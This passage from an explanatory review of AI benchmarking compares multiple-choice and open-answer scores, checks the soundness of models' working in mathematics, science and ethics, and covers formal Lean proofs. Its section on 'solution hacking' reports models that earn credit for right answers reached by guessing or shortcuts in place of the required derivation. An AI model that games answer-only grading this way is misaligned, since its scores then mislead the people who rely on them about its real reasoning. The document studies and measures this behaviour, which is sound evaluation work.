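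Agreement can be even weaker for questions about images. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven models with and without options and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs ranked in the same order in both formats minus the share ranked in opposite orders. Tau was 0.67 and 0.52 on two sets of questions about high-resolution images, but 0.09 on A-OKVQA, a test of general knowledge about pictures. The formats therefore agreed on roughly 83% and 76% of pairs in the first two sets and 55% in A-OKVQA, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

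One reason is that the multiple-choice ranking was unstable, so it couldn't reliably match any other ranking. Rosenthal and colleagues tried 48 ways of laying out the same options, for example with "(a)" or "A." as labels and with commas or line breaks between them. On A-OKVQA, a change of layout moved the model LLaVA-OV from second-last place to first and changed its accuracy by nearly 50 points. Models read text in chunks called tokens, and in some layouts the bracket and the letter merge into one token, so the letter the model has to answer with never appears as its own token in the question.

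The open-ended ranking has weaknesses too. An LLM judge graded the free-form answers, and some of the tested models are from the same model family as the judge. The researchers didn't validate the judge's verdicts on every dataset.

### Full answers about long recordings

The most informative study of this kind is *LongAudioSpan* (Huang, Chu and colleagues, 2026), because it grades whole answers in detail. Its 360 recordings, such as interviews and presentations, last from ten minutes to more than two hours. A language model wrote 1,080 questions about them, and human reviewers checked each one against the audio. Each question has a version with four answer options and an open version. Some questions are about what happened or when, while others require interpretation or inference, such as why a speaker changed position.

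LLM judges grade each open answer against a rubric written for that question. "Essential" criteria (weight 1) cover the direct answer, and "supporting" criteria (weight 0.5) cover details that back it up. The judges mark each claim as correct, partly correct or wrong. Where timing matters, they also check whether the model placed the event within five seconds of the correct time. A good score requires much more than a matching name or number, but the rubric doesn't cover each step of an argument, so the score is closer to a measure of groundedness than of soundness.

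Huang and colleagues compared the two formats question by question for five closed models from Google and Alibaba:

| Model (best open answers first) | Average rubric score (%) | Accuracy with options (%) | Rubric score when the choice was wrong | Rubric score when the choice was right | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.4 | 66.2 | 43.7 | 59.9 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni Plus | 50.8 | 74.5 | 35.8 | 56.0 | 0.66 |
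| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3 | 72.4 | 34.4 | 54.9 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni Flash | 42.3 | 68.1 | 32.9 | 46.7 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.2 | 62.0 | 25.1 | 51.1 | 0.71 |
| All five together | 47.6 | 68.6 | 34.1 | 53.8 | 0.65 |

When a model chose the right option, its open answer to the same question earned 53.8% of the available credit on average, compared with 34.1% when it chose the wrong option. Choosing the right option is therefore a weak sign of a better open answer.

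The last column gives the AUC (area under the curve), which measures how well the multiple-choice result separates good open answers from poor ones. If we draw one question at random from those a model got right with options and another from those it got wrong, the AUC is the probability that the open answer to the first has the higher rubric score, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 means the multiple-choice result gives no information, and 1 means it separates the two groups perfectly. The overall AUC is 0.65, so someone who used the multiple-choice result to guess which of the two open answers was better would be right about two times in three.

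Huang and colleagues also counted clear passes and failures. An open answer passed if it scored at least 80% on the rubric and failed if it scored 20% or less. About 39% of the answers fell in between. Of all the answers, 21% passed in both formats, 15% failed in both, 19% passed only with options, and 6% passed only in open form. Excluding the unclear cases, a model that chose the right option also passed the open version about 53% of the time (21% out of 40%), compared with 29% (6% out of 21%) for a model that chose wrongly.

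One question was when the first customer testimonial begins in a recording of about ten minutes. All five models chose the correct time, 08:12, from a list. Without the list, none gave the correct time, and their answers ranged from 01:14 to 08:44. Picking the option nearest to their own estimate doesn't fully explain their success, because one model answered 08:31 without the list, which is closer to the wrong option 08:24. A list of times may let a model check a few moments in the recording that it couldn't have found by itself.

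Answer options can also mislead models. On a question that asked for a summary, all five models answered correctly without options, but none chose the correct answer from the list, and four picked a more dramatic alternative.

Results differ between formats partly because the rubric requires precise timing. On questions about when something happened, the models' rubric scores were 53% of their multiple-choice scores. But timing questions can't explain all of the difference, since the AUC was between 0.62 and 0.66 for each of the three broad types of question, including those that required inference.

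Multiple-choice accuracy is also a poor guide to which of the five models gives the best open answers. Gemini 3 Flash had the second-lowest accuracy and the highest rubric score. On the pooled averages, open answers score about 20 points higher on the rubric when the model chose the right option (53.8 versus 34.1), so a model with 10 points more accuracy would gain only about 2 points on the rubric. The models' rubric scores differ by up to 13 points, mostly because some models write better answers whether or not they chose the right option.

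Across the five models, accuracy and rubric score correlate at about 0.48. Adding the ten weaker configurations of models with public weights raises the correlation to 0.93. These models could process only the first 30 to 80 minutes of a recording, which lowers both scores on longer recordings.

### How the options help

Answer options let a model rule out wrong answers, and they can contain clues to the right one. Chandak and colleagues noticed that models often begin a multiple-choice question by solving it without using the options. If their result isn't on the list, they try again or check the options one by one. The list can thus reveal a mistake that would have gone unnoticed without options.

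To measure how well the options alone predict the answer, Chandak and colleagues trained a small language model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing would give 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing would give 10%. MMLU-Pro may be easier than MMLU to answer without the question because GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of its wrong options, which may differ in style from the right ones. The model scored 83% on the second version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions with two options per question.

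These scores show that the clues exist, but not that ordinary models rely on them. Before this training, the same small model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested 12 language models without such training. Given only the options, all beat chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7% right on ARC, a test of school science.

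Balepur and colleagues then read 180 of the explanations that three models wrote while answering ARC questions from the options alone. In some, the model relied on a shallow clue, for example choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, rejected false statements or guessed the missing question. The guessed question matched the real one 83% of the time when the model chose the correct option, and 9% of the time when it chose a wrong one. The explanations passed several checks but may still not reflect how the models reached their answers. If they are roughly accurate, a model can choose correct answers on a multiple-choice test by reasoning well about something other than the question.

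It also matters when a model sees the options. Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026), in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, studied AI agents that search a video for evidence before they answer. They let each agent finish its search without the options, then revealed them for the final choice. The delay hardly changed the results for an agent called Gaia on EgoSchema, one of six sets of video questions. Gaia got 81.0% right with the options from the start and 80.8% when it saw them only at the end. In this case, the options helped the agent choose an answer but not find evidence.

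When Gaia answered the same questions without answer options, one LLM judge accepted 18.2% of its answers and another accepted 24.2%. But when a different language model matched each free answer to the closest option, 72.8% of the matches were correct. Most of the free answers contained enough information to identify the right option, but not enough for the judges to accept them. A large gap between formats can therefore result from vague answers and strict marking as well as from guessing.

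Piercy and colleagues point to different results on text questions from Raman and colleagues, who tested 27 models. The models scored higher with answer options than without them if the options came before the reasoning, but this advantage largely disappeared if the options came only afterwards.

### Scoring the working and the choice separately

The studies so far compare one kind of answer with another. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* also examined the reasoning behind each choice. The researchers turned 300 school mathematics problems and 300 simple logic puzzles into short-answer, multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, and gave them to five models, all from 2024 or earlier. Human checkers accepted the reasoning only if every step was correct, whatever the final choice. For short answers, the study counted the reasoning as correct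 if the answer was, so only the multiple-choice and true-or-false questions provide a separate check of the reasoning.

On the mathematics problems, the format often affected which option a model chose much more than how it reasoned. GPT-3.5 reasoned correctly on about 80% of the problems in every multiple-choice version. It chose the right option 84% of the time in the version where that option was always one of the listed numbers, but only 17% of the time in the version where it was always "something else". The score was so low because the model often worked out the right number, failed to find it on the list and then chose the closest one.

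A model can just as easily score well on true-or-false questions while reasoning poorly. Google's Gemma 7B was right on 98% of the mathematics questions whose answer was "true" and 10% of those whose answer was "false", because it nearly always answered "true". Its reasoning was correct on 57% of the "true" questions and 46% of the "false" ones. On the "true" questions alone, Gemma had the highest label accuracy of the five models but ranked fourth on reasoning. When the "true" and "false" results are averaged, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B rank first, second and third on both measures.

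The logic puzzles show that the question format can also change a model's reasoning, not just how it reports its answer. GPT-4o reasoned correctly on 82% of the puzzles whose right answer was on the list, but on only 42% of those whose right answer was "something else". Gemma's reasoning accuracy fell from 31% on "true" questions to 3% on "false" ones.

### Why some rankings survive

A model's rank without options depends on its score with options and on how many points it loses when the options are removed. Suppose model X scores 80% with options and model Y scores 75%. If X loses 20 points and Y loses 10, Y overtakes X by 65% to 60%. If both lose 15 points, or if Y loses more than X, X stays ahead. Rankings therefore stay the same when the gaps between the models' scores are larger than the differences in their losses, or when the weaker models lose the most. Both conditions were true of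 the news chatbots.

In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) measured these losses without having to grade free answers. They pooled the options from several questions about the same text, image or topic into one list, and the model had to assign an answer from that list to each question. Five questions with four options each give a list of 20. A model that recognises the right answer should lose no accuracy, but one that relied on ruling out three weak alternatives has many more to rule out. The researchers call the drop in accuracy the "elimination credit".

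The longer list doesn't cause the drop by itself. Eltahir and colleagues tested this on QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages, by replacing the wrong options with correct answers to unrelated questions while keeping the list the same length. Every text model scored at least as well as in ordinary multiple choice. With the original wrong options, the six models that had scored above 80% lost at most 14 points, and the five weaker ones lost 15 to 24. Because the weaker models generally lost more, the ranking barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.97. The models that changed places had close scores. For example, the open model gpt-oss-120b had led Gemma 3 12B by 3.5 points but fell behind because it lost 20 points while Gemma lost 15.

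The losses followed a different pattern on MMMU-Pro, a set of exam questions with images. The two models with the lowest multiple-choice scores lost only 6 and 8 points, while InternVL3-8B, which had ranked fourth, lost 18 and fell to last. The rank correlation there was 0.65.

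## Checking the working behind correct answers in mathematics and science

Comparing a model's scores with and without answer options shows how much the options help, but not why the model got a particular question right. Finding that out requires reading the working behind its correct answers. Mathematics and science are the best subjects for this, because few people dispute the answer key and trained readers largely agree on what counts as a valid derivation. In ViLBias, by contrast, both the label "biased" and the reasons for it are matters of judgement.

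Many questions in these subjects have no list of options, so the model has to supply a number or a formula. Blind guesses succeed less often, but answer-only marking has the same weakness as label accuracy because the marking program reads only the last line. Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, give a practice problem that shows how a model could get that line right without a proof. The task is to find the largest constant C for which

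√(a² + (1 − b)²) + √(b² + (1 − c)²) + √(c² + (1 − a)²) ≥ C

holds for all real numbers a, b and c. A model might assume that the left side is smallest when the three numbers are equal. It would then only have to minimise 3√(t² + (1 − t)²), which is smallest at t = ½ and gives C = 3√2/2. That is the right answer, but the model hasn't ruled out that some unequal values make the left side smaller still. Ruling this out is the hard part of the problem, and the published solution does it with a general theorem called Minkowski's inequality.

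### Olympiad problems in 2025

Several studies in 2025 used problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school pupils, or problems of similar difficulty. In *Brains vs. Bytes*, Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues (2025) gave five models 455 problems from the IMO shortlists of 2009 to 2023. Seven evaluators, all former olympiad medallists or people with doctoral training in a relevant field, read the solutions and counted one as correct only if it dealt with every part of the problem and contained no significant error.

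Most of these problems ask for a proof, but some also have a definite final answer. For those, the researchers reported how often the answer was right and how often a right answer came with a correct solution:

| Model | Final answers right (%) | Right answers with a correct solution (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 63.2 | 0 |
| o3-mini | 48.3 | 14.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 43.8 | 0 |
| o1-mini | 35.0 | 0 |
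| o1 | 30.8 | 12.5 |

The last column, s, shows the soundness among correct answers, which is close to zero for every model. The model with the most correct answers did not give a correct solution for any of them. The differences between models mean little, though, because the percentages are probably based on very few solutions. One in eight gives 12.5%, for example, and two in 14 gives 14.3%. These well-known problems may also have been in the models' training data, which could have supplied some answers without the arguments for them.

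In four of the five models, the most common flaw was an invented theorem or fact. Other flaws included drawing a general conclusion from a few examples and proposing a method without justifying it. One problem was to find every function f that satisfies f(x² − y²) = x·f(x) − y·f(y). A model tried f(x) = kx, which fits, and gave it as the solution. The answer is right, but the model never showed that no other function fits.

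*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested models' answers and proofs on separate sets of problems. Its benchmark, IMO-Bench, has 400 problems with short answers and 60 that require a proof. Experts reworded or altered the short-answer problems so that models couldn't rely on memory. Human experts graded each proof from 0 to 7 points. The table gives the results for seven of the models, with proof scores as a percentage of the available points.

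| Model | Short answers (%) | Basic proofs (%) | Advanced proofs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Think (IMO Gold) | 80.0 | 89.0 | 65.7 |
| Grok 4 | 73.1 | 46.7 | 18.6 |
| o4-mini | 67.9 | 37.6 | 11.4 |
| GPT-5 | 65.6 | 59.0 | 20.0 |
| o3 | 61.1 | 54.8 | 20.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 60.8 | 29.0 | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22.3 | 11.9 | 2.9 |

Across the 13 models with all three scores, short-answer scores correlate with scores on basic proofs at 0.79 and on advanced proofs at 0.67. These correlations are close to the 0.72 in the law exams, which also tested the two skills on different questions. In 64 of the 78 pairs of models, the model with the better short-answer score also wrote better advanced proofs. The exceptions are again large. For example, DeepSeek R1 and o3 scored almost the same on short answers, but o3 earned more than five times as many points on the advanced proofs.

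The answer problems and proof problems are different, so the drop in scores from answers to proofs doesn't measure the share of right answers with bad reasoning. The proof problems may be harder. The top model also had an advantage because its developer, Google DeepMind, built IMO-Bench and used it while preparing that model for the 2025 olympiad.

Sheng and colleagues did score answers and working on the same problems. For their benchmark, IneqMath, IMO medallists wrote 200 new inequality problems. In some, the model must find the best constant, as in the example above, and in the others it must choose which of six options describes the relation between two expressions. One LLM judge checked the final answer, and four others each checked for one flaw: generalising from an example, skipping a necessary step, using approximations where the proof needs exact values, and miscalculating. A solution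 had to pass all five.

Grok 3 mini answered the most questions correctly of the 29 models (71.5%), but only 6.0% of its solutions passed every judge, which gives a ratio, s, of 0.08. OpenAI's o3 answered only 37.0% correctly, but 21.0% of its solutions passed, for an s of 0.57. On this benchmark, the most accurate model was a much worse choice than o3 for someone who needed sound reasoning as well as a correct answer.

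The judges' mistakes explain only part of these low scores. The arithmetic judge agreed with human labels on just 71% of a development set, but it rarely rejected a solution. Most rejections came from the judge that checked for skipped steps, which agreed with human labels 96% of the time and rejected 85% of solutions on average. A limit on reasoning length also distorted some results. Gemini 2.5 Pro got only 7.0% of the answers right under the standard limit, and both Gemini and o3 improved when Sheng and colleagues raised it.

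### Shortcuts in newer models

The models of 2026 are far stronger, so researchers have had to ask a finer question about their correct answers. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, studied what they call solution hacking. A solution is hacked if its final answer is right but, at an essential step, a shortcut replaces the reasoning that the problem was meant to test. Three questions decide the matter:

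- Does the shortcut replace a step that the problem was designed to test? Guessing a minor intermediate value doesn't count.
- Does it avoid the required reasoning, or is it a legitimate alternative? A method may differ from the reference solution and still be acceptable.
- Does the working establish the answer by itself, or does it only show that the answer fits some of the conditions?

In one chemistry problem, a model had to identify a thallium salt that is 81% thallium by mass. It recalled thallium sulfate and confirmed that the percentage fits, but it never calculated the percentages for the carbonate (87%) and the nitrate (77%), which would have ruled them out. Trying candidates is acceptable when the model first uses the data to narrow the possibilities and then eliminates the alternatives, as it did in a similar problem about an iron salt.

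The main example in mathematics is more debatable. The problem is to find the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the number's sixth root, about 200,162, then tested the odd numbers between 200,130 and 200,200 for primality and multiplied runs of primes until one product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack on all three questions, because the model used a local search instead of the number theory that the problem was meant to test.

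On the third question, their verdict seems wrong. A whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so six primes with the right product must be the answer. The working is sound even if it doesn't show the skill the problem's author had in mind. A solution can therefore be "hacked" without being unsound, and the rates below measure how often solutions are hacked.

### How often shortcuts earned credit

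To find out what experts would call a hack, Ren and colleagues collected solutions to hard problems from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then sampled 300, including 107 that an automated auditor had flagged as suspicious. Specialists with doctorates in mathematics, physics or chemistry, one per solution, labelled them without knowing the auditor's verdict. They judged 35.2% to be hacked: 45.9% in mathematics, 33.0% in chemistry and 26.5% in physics. Because suspicious solutions were overrepresented in the sample, these figures don't measure how common hacking is in general.

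The researchers used a panel of three LLM judges, adjusted to follow the experts' labels. The judges saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer, and no model voted on its own solutions. The panel agreed with the experts on 75.4% of the sample.

The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook problems, 28.3% of solutions to competition problems and 37.4% of solutions to Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by specialists. Part of the rise comes from weak models, which were not tested on the easy problems. When only the strongest version of each model family is counted, the figures are 2.2%, 16.1% and 26.3%.

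The type of answer matters as well as the difficulty of the question. The panel flagged 42% of solutions to the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam but only 16% on PHYBench, a hard physics test. Ren and colleagues suggest that whole numbers and names are easier to guess and check than the formulas that PHYBench requires.

These rates are calculated over all solutions, including those with wrong answers, although only solutions with correct answers can count as hacked. For answer-only scoring, the relevant figure is the share of correct answers that were hacked, which ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, an older model included as a weak reference. The other nine models were between 11% and 29%.

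Ren and colleagues also define derivation-adjusted accuracy, the share of all problems on which the answer is right and the solution isn't hacked. If h is the hacked share of the correct answers, then

derivation-adjusted accuracy = A·(1 − h)

This has the same form as R = A·s, with the share not hacked (1 − h) in place of the share that is sound (s). GPT-5.5, for example, had an accuracy of 48.1% and an h of 21.0%, which gives 38.0%. That ranks it below Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had fewer right answers.

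According to Ren and colleagues, the hacked share of correct answers grows steeply as models get weaker. Across the 11 models, the correlation between this share and accuracy is −0.72, but it weakens to −0.50 without GPT-4.1. GPT-5.2 was right on only 19.6% of the problems, yet 19.0% of its correct answers were hacked, a slightly lower share than GPT-5.5's. Accuracy was a weak guide to whether a model had derived a given correct answer.

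Newer versions of a model usually hacked less, but not always. On a fixed set of problems, the share of all solutions a judge flagged fell from 49.5% to 37.0% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4. It fell from 50.3% to 20.4% between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, then rose to 35.2% with Opus 4.8, which also got fewer answers right.

The researchers call all their rates lower bounds because the panel missed 39% of the hacks that the experts had found and wrongly flagged only 17% of the clean solutions. This doesn't follow for every model, because with those error rates the panel would overcount hacks whenever their true share was below about 30%. There would then be so many clean solutions that the wrong flags would outnumber the missed hacks. Most of the shares among correct answers are below that level.

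However, the panel flagged only 2.2% of the easy solutions, so it must make fewer false alarms on some problems. Ren and colleagues also corrected the rates from an earlier, single judge to account for how they had drawn the sample. This raised the estimates for the three strongest models in every subject, for example from 31% to about 37% in mathematics. The rates are therefore probably not exaggerated overall, but the figure for any one model is rough.

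A solution that isn't hacked may still contain errors. Ren and colleagues ran an ordinary step checker, which looks for mistakes in individual steps, on 226 solutions with correct answers. It found no mistakes in 14.7% of the hacked solutions, since searching for an answer can be done without mistakes. It also reported mistakes in 53.0% of the solutions that weren't hacked. Some of those reports may be false alarms, but derivation-adjusted accuracy isn't a count of flawless solutions.

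### Telling models not to take shortcuts

If a model takes shortcuts only for convenience, it should be able to derive the same answers when told not to use them. Ren and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems in all three subjects. They added one of four instructions to the question, each of which also let the model say it couldn't solve the problem rigorously.

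| Added instruction | Accuracy (%) | Derivation-adjusted accuracy (%) | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5 | 34.7 | 0.0 |
| Explain the grading rule, but allow justified searches | 39.8 | 35.1 | 13.1 |
| Avoid a list of forbidden shortcuts | 38.3 | 34.8 | 13.2 |
| Prove that the answer is the only possible one | 37.6 | 34.1 | 16.5 |
| Commit to a method first, then mark any guessed steps | 33.3 | 31.3 | 22.5 |

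Under the strictest instruction, accuracy fell by 8.2 points and derivation-adjusted accuracy fell by 3.4. Ren and colleagues argue that if the models could have derived the hacked answers, derivation-adjusted accuracy should have risen. Instead, the models mostly gave up, so the researchers conclude that much of the lost score had never reflected that ability.

The weakness is that the models also abstained from problems they could solve. Of the 8.2-point drop in accuracy, 4.8 points came from fewer hacked answers and 3.4 from fewer answers with acceptable derivations. In physics, where hacks had rarely earned credit, most of the loss came from fewer answers with acceptable derivations. Accuracy there fell from 28.1% to 21.2%, and derivation-adjusted accuracy fell from 26.7% to 20.9%. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8 points of derivation-adjusted accuracy across the three subjects. A model that abstains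 under a strict rule may be unsure whether its proof would satisfy the grader.

The results from the mildest instruction better support the researchers' reading, since it lowered accuracy by 1.7 points but slightly raised derivation-adjusted accuracy. On competition mathematics, where the models were more often able to solve the problems, asking them to prove that no other answer was possible raised derivation-adjusted accuracy from 51.9% to 56.2%. The models had evidently used some of the shortcuts there in place of derivations they could produce.

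### Models that write full proofs

In early 2025, models' working was almost never sound, but that is no longer true of the best models. In *Proof or Bluff* (2025), experts graded answers to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, and every model struggled. The training company Enterprise DNA reports that GPT-5.4 scored 95% on the 2026 contest, although a jury of three models did the grading.

Human graders have since confirmed the improvement on new problems. Nvidia entered the 2026 IMO with a system built on its Nemotron models, and the official graders gave it 30 of 42 points, one more than a gold medal required. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes how the system generated many proofs and used a panel of models to select which to submit. Four of the six submitted proofs earned full marks. The panel had also accepted the other two, which earned only two points between them.

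*AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) tested five models on the same six problems, awarding seven points for a complete argument and none if an essential step lacked a proof. A different model audited each proof, and three past IMO medallists reviewed the audits. Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems. The other four models failed to solve Problem 3 in any of 18 attempts.

A proof score also depends on the software that organises a model's attempts. The open model GLM 5.2 averaged 20.7 points in its developer's coding agent and 32.0 in AutoFyn, which would have been enough for a gold medal. Because the model was the same, the difference reflects how the software helped it search for and revise its proofs.

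Expert grading of this kind is very recent in research mathematics. The results of the second round of a test called First Proof came out on 10 June 2026. Nature describes that round as the first to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

These contests measure the argument directly and have no separate score for the final answer, so they don't yield a value for s. They show that the best models can now write complete, valid proofs for hard problems, which the models in *Brains vs. Bytes* almost never did.

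### Proofs that a computer checks

Human graders can't keep up with the longest new proofs. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He produced it with Claude, and it consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel accepts a Lean proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps.

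Formal proof checking closes the gap between answers and reasoning because the computer checks the reasoning itself. Lean rejects a faulty derivation even if the theorem is true, so no item can combine a right answer with an unsound rationale. A valid proof proves the theorem whether the model found it by insight or by trying thousands of candidates.

The check does depend on a few conditions besides the logic. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof one day after its release on the basis of four:

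1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where specialists had examined it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement. Two independent tools compared the theorem at the end of the proof with the version in Mathlib.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel and several independent checkers, some in other programming languages, accepted it.

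The first and third conditions guard against the main remaining danger, a valid proof of the wrong statement. If a model left out a requirement when translating a problem into Lean, the kernel would accept a correct proof of an easier theorem. For the Riemann hypothesis, the communities avoided this by using a definition that existed before the proof. A new problem has no such definition, so a person or another model has to compare the formal version with the original.

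A Lean proof also doesn't certify the explanation that a model writes alongside it. *Magenta* (2026), a system that writes both an ordinary solution and a Lean proof, uses a final judge to compare the two. If the ordinary solution contains an argument that the Lean proof omits, the solution counts as incomplete.

A proof can be valid even if people can't follow it. The written versions of Alpöge's proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he released only the code and a short note. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, points out that the checks establish the result without explaining it. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reported in September that some researchers already publish a Lean proof first, to claim a theorem, and write the readable version later. Readers who want to learn why the theorem is true have to wait for that version.

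A failed check is weaker evidence about a model's reasoning than a passed one. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, asked 24 models to write proofs in a very simple formal language for logic. They checked each proof twice, first strictly and then with a program that repairs small slips, such as using the rule for the wrong direction of an "if and only if". Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 60% under the strict check to 94% under the tolerant one, and GPT-5.2's rose from 84% to 98%. Many of the proofs that the strict check rejected had a good argument with a faulty line.

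### Finding the error in a proof

Arkoudas and Batzoglou also tested whether models can check proofs. They collected 300 short proofs in the same formal language, half of them correct. The model had to say whether each proof was correct and, if not, identify the first error. The researchers then rescored the same responses on the yes-or-no verdict alone, which is ordinary label accuracy.

| Model | Verdict only | Verdict and first error |
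|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| o3 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o | 0.51 | 0.23 |

GPT-4o scored 0.51 on the verdicts, which is no better than guessing at random, since half of the proofs are correct. Its score on the full task was less than half of that. A correct proof has no error to identify, so the difference must come from the roughly 84 of the 150 flawed proofs that GPT-4o rejected for the wrong reason. The top models' two scores differ by only 2 or 3 points, so when these models correctly rejected a proof, they nearly always identified the right error.

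Across all 24 models, verdict scores and full-task scores correlate at 0.99, partly because a wrong verdict earns nothing on either measure. Verdict scores rank the models in almost the same order as full-task scores, but they greatly understate the gap between weak and strong models. GPT-4o's score is 53% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's on verdicts and 24% on the full task.

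## Checking the reasons in ethics, medicine, humour and fact-checking

Where there is more room for judgement than in mathematics, two competent people can reach the same verdict for different reasons, and both can be right. One may think it was wrong to read a friend's diary because the reader had promised not to, and another because a diary is private. If a benchmark's reference rationale mentions only the promise, a model that cites privacy will fail the comparison even though its reason is good.

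A model's reason can therefore differ from the reference without being wrong. To interpret a mismatch, researchers need to know how often people's reasons match each other, or have graders judge the model's argument on its own merits.

### Same verdict, different grounds

Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, compared people's reasons with each other as well as with models' reasons. They selected 500 short scenarios from ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgements. Three human annotators and seven models gave a verdict on each. For three of the five kinds of scenario (everyday wrongs, excuses for neglecting a duty, and claims about what someone deserves), the annotators and models also picked their reasons from a fixed list.

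The three strongest models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2) matched the majority human verdict on 88% to 89% of the items, but their reasons matched less well. In one item, a driver who is supposed to pay at a toll booth refuses with the excuse "No because I stole this car". All the annotators and models rejected the excuse. Two of the three annotators marked it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, but every model marked it as morally wrong.

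The table below shows how closely the reasons agreed. Where annotators could choose several principles, such as harm, honesty and respect, the score is the number of principles both annotators chose divided by the number at least one chose. For example, if one person chooses harm and honesty and another chooses harm and respect, the score is 1/3. In the last two rows, the score is the share of pairs that chose the same reason.

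| Reasons compared | Two people | A person and a model | Two of the strongest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, everyday wrongs | 0.420 | 0.350 | 0.687 |
| Principles, excuses | 0.265 | 0.235 | 0.478 |
| Why the excuse fails or holds | 0.632 | 0.537 | 0.767 |
| Why someone does or doesn't deserve something | 0.727 | 0.648 | 0.760 |

Machidon and colleagues conclude that agreement on labels can hide different moral grounds. The first column weakens that conclusion because it shows that people also often chose different reasons from one another. The overlap score for a person and a model is 83% to 89% of the score for two people. Most of the low overlap between people and models therefore comes from scenarios that support several reasons.

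But the models differed from people in consistent ways, which ordinary variation wouldn't explain. When judging excuses, people most often chose "irrelevant" (38% of the time), while the strongest models most often chose "morally wrong" (57%). People also cited promise-keeping more than any other principle in these cases, and models cited it far less.

Some of these differences look like mistakes by the models. One excuse for not walking the dog soon is that the speaker walked him yesterday. All the annotators called this irrelevant, but several models called it morally wrong. The excuse fails because the dog still needs a walk today. Other differences are matters of opinion. All the annotators thought that someone who sells a customer a nice truck deserves the customer's recommendation, and most of the models disagreed. The annotators came from a pool of five people with a broadly Central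 European background, so their majority view doesn't settle what is morally right.

Agreement on verdicts also poorly predicted which models gave human-like reasons. Claude and Gemini matched 88.9% and 88.7% of the verdicts, but Gemini's choice of reasons differed considerably more from the human pattern. The 12-billion-parameter and 27-billion-parameter versions of GaMS, a Slovene-centred open model, matched 79.9% and 80.0%, but the smaller version's reasons were much further from the annotators'.

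### Scoring moral analysis without a verdict

MoReBench, which Chiu and colleagues introduced in 2025, scores a model's analysis of moral dilemmas and not its verdicts. Professional philosophers wrote rubrics for the 1,000 dilemmas, each with 10 to 30 weighted criteria, such as whether the response identifies the people affected. An LLM judge decides whether the analysis meets each criterion. Chiu and colleagues found that results on existing mathematics, coding and science benchmarks don't predict MoReBench scores.

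Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, rescored 13 models on the 500 public dilemmas. The models scored between 63.4 and 75.1 out of 100, averaging 70.9. These results fit the finding that general ability is a poor predictor of moral reasoning, since the small model Qwen 3.5 9B scored 72.4 and OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.4 scored 70.2.

Zhu and Lazar argue that these scores underestimate the models, partly because of how the benchmark elicits their reasoning. Someone who writes a free analysis of a dilemma usually develops one line of argument and leaves out some considerations. Zhu and Lazar therefore had models write rubrics for the dilemmas, as the philosophers had. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, GPT-5.4's rubrics covered 88% of the content of the philosophers' rubrics, while its free analyses scored 68%. The model could evidently identify many considerations that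 its free analyses left out.

This is good evidence about what the models know, but weaker evidence about how well they reason. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, went from 54% to 86% when it wrote rubrics, which put it above Gemini 2.5 Pro (84%). A test on which these two models do about equally well can't show which one reasons better. Models also get credit for listing a consideration even if they don't weigh it against the others.

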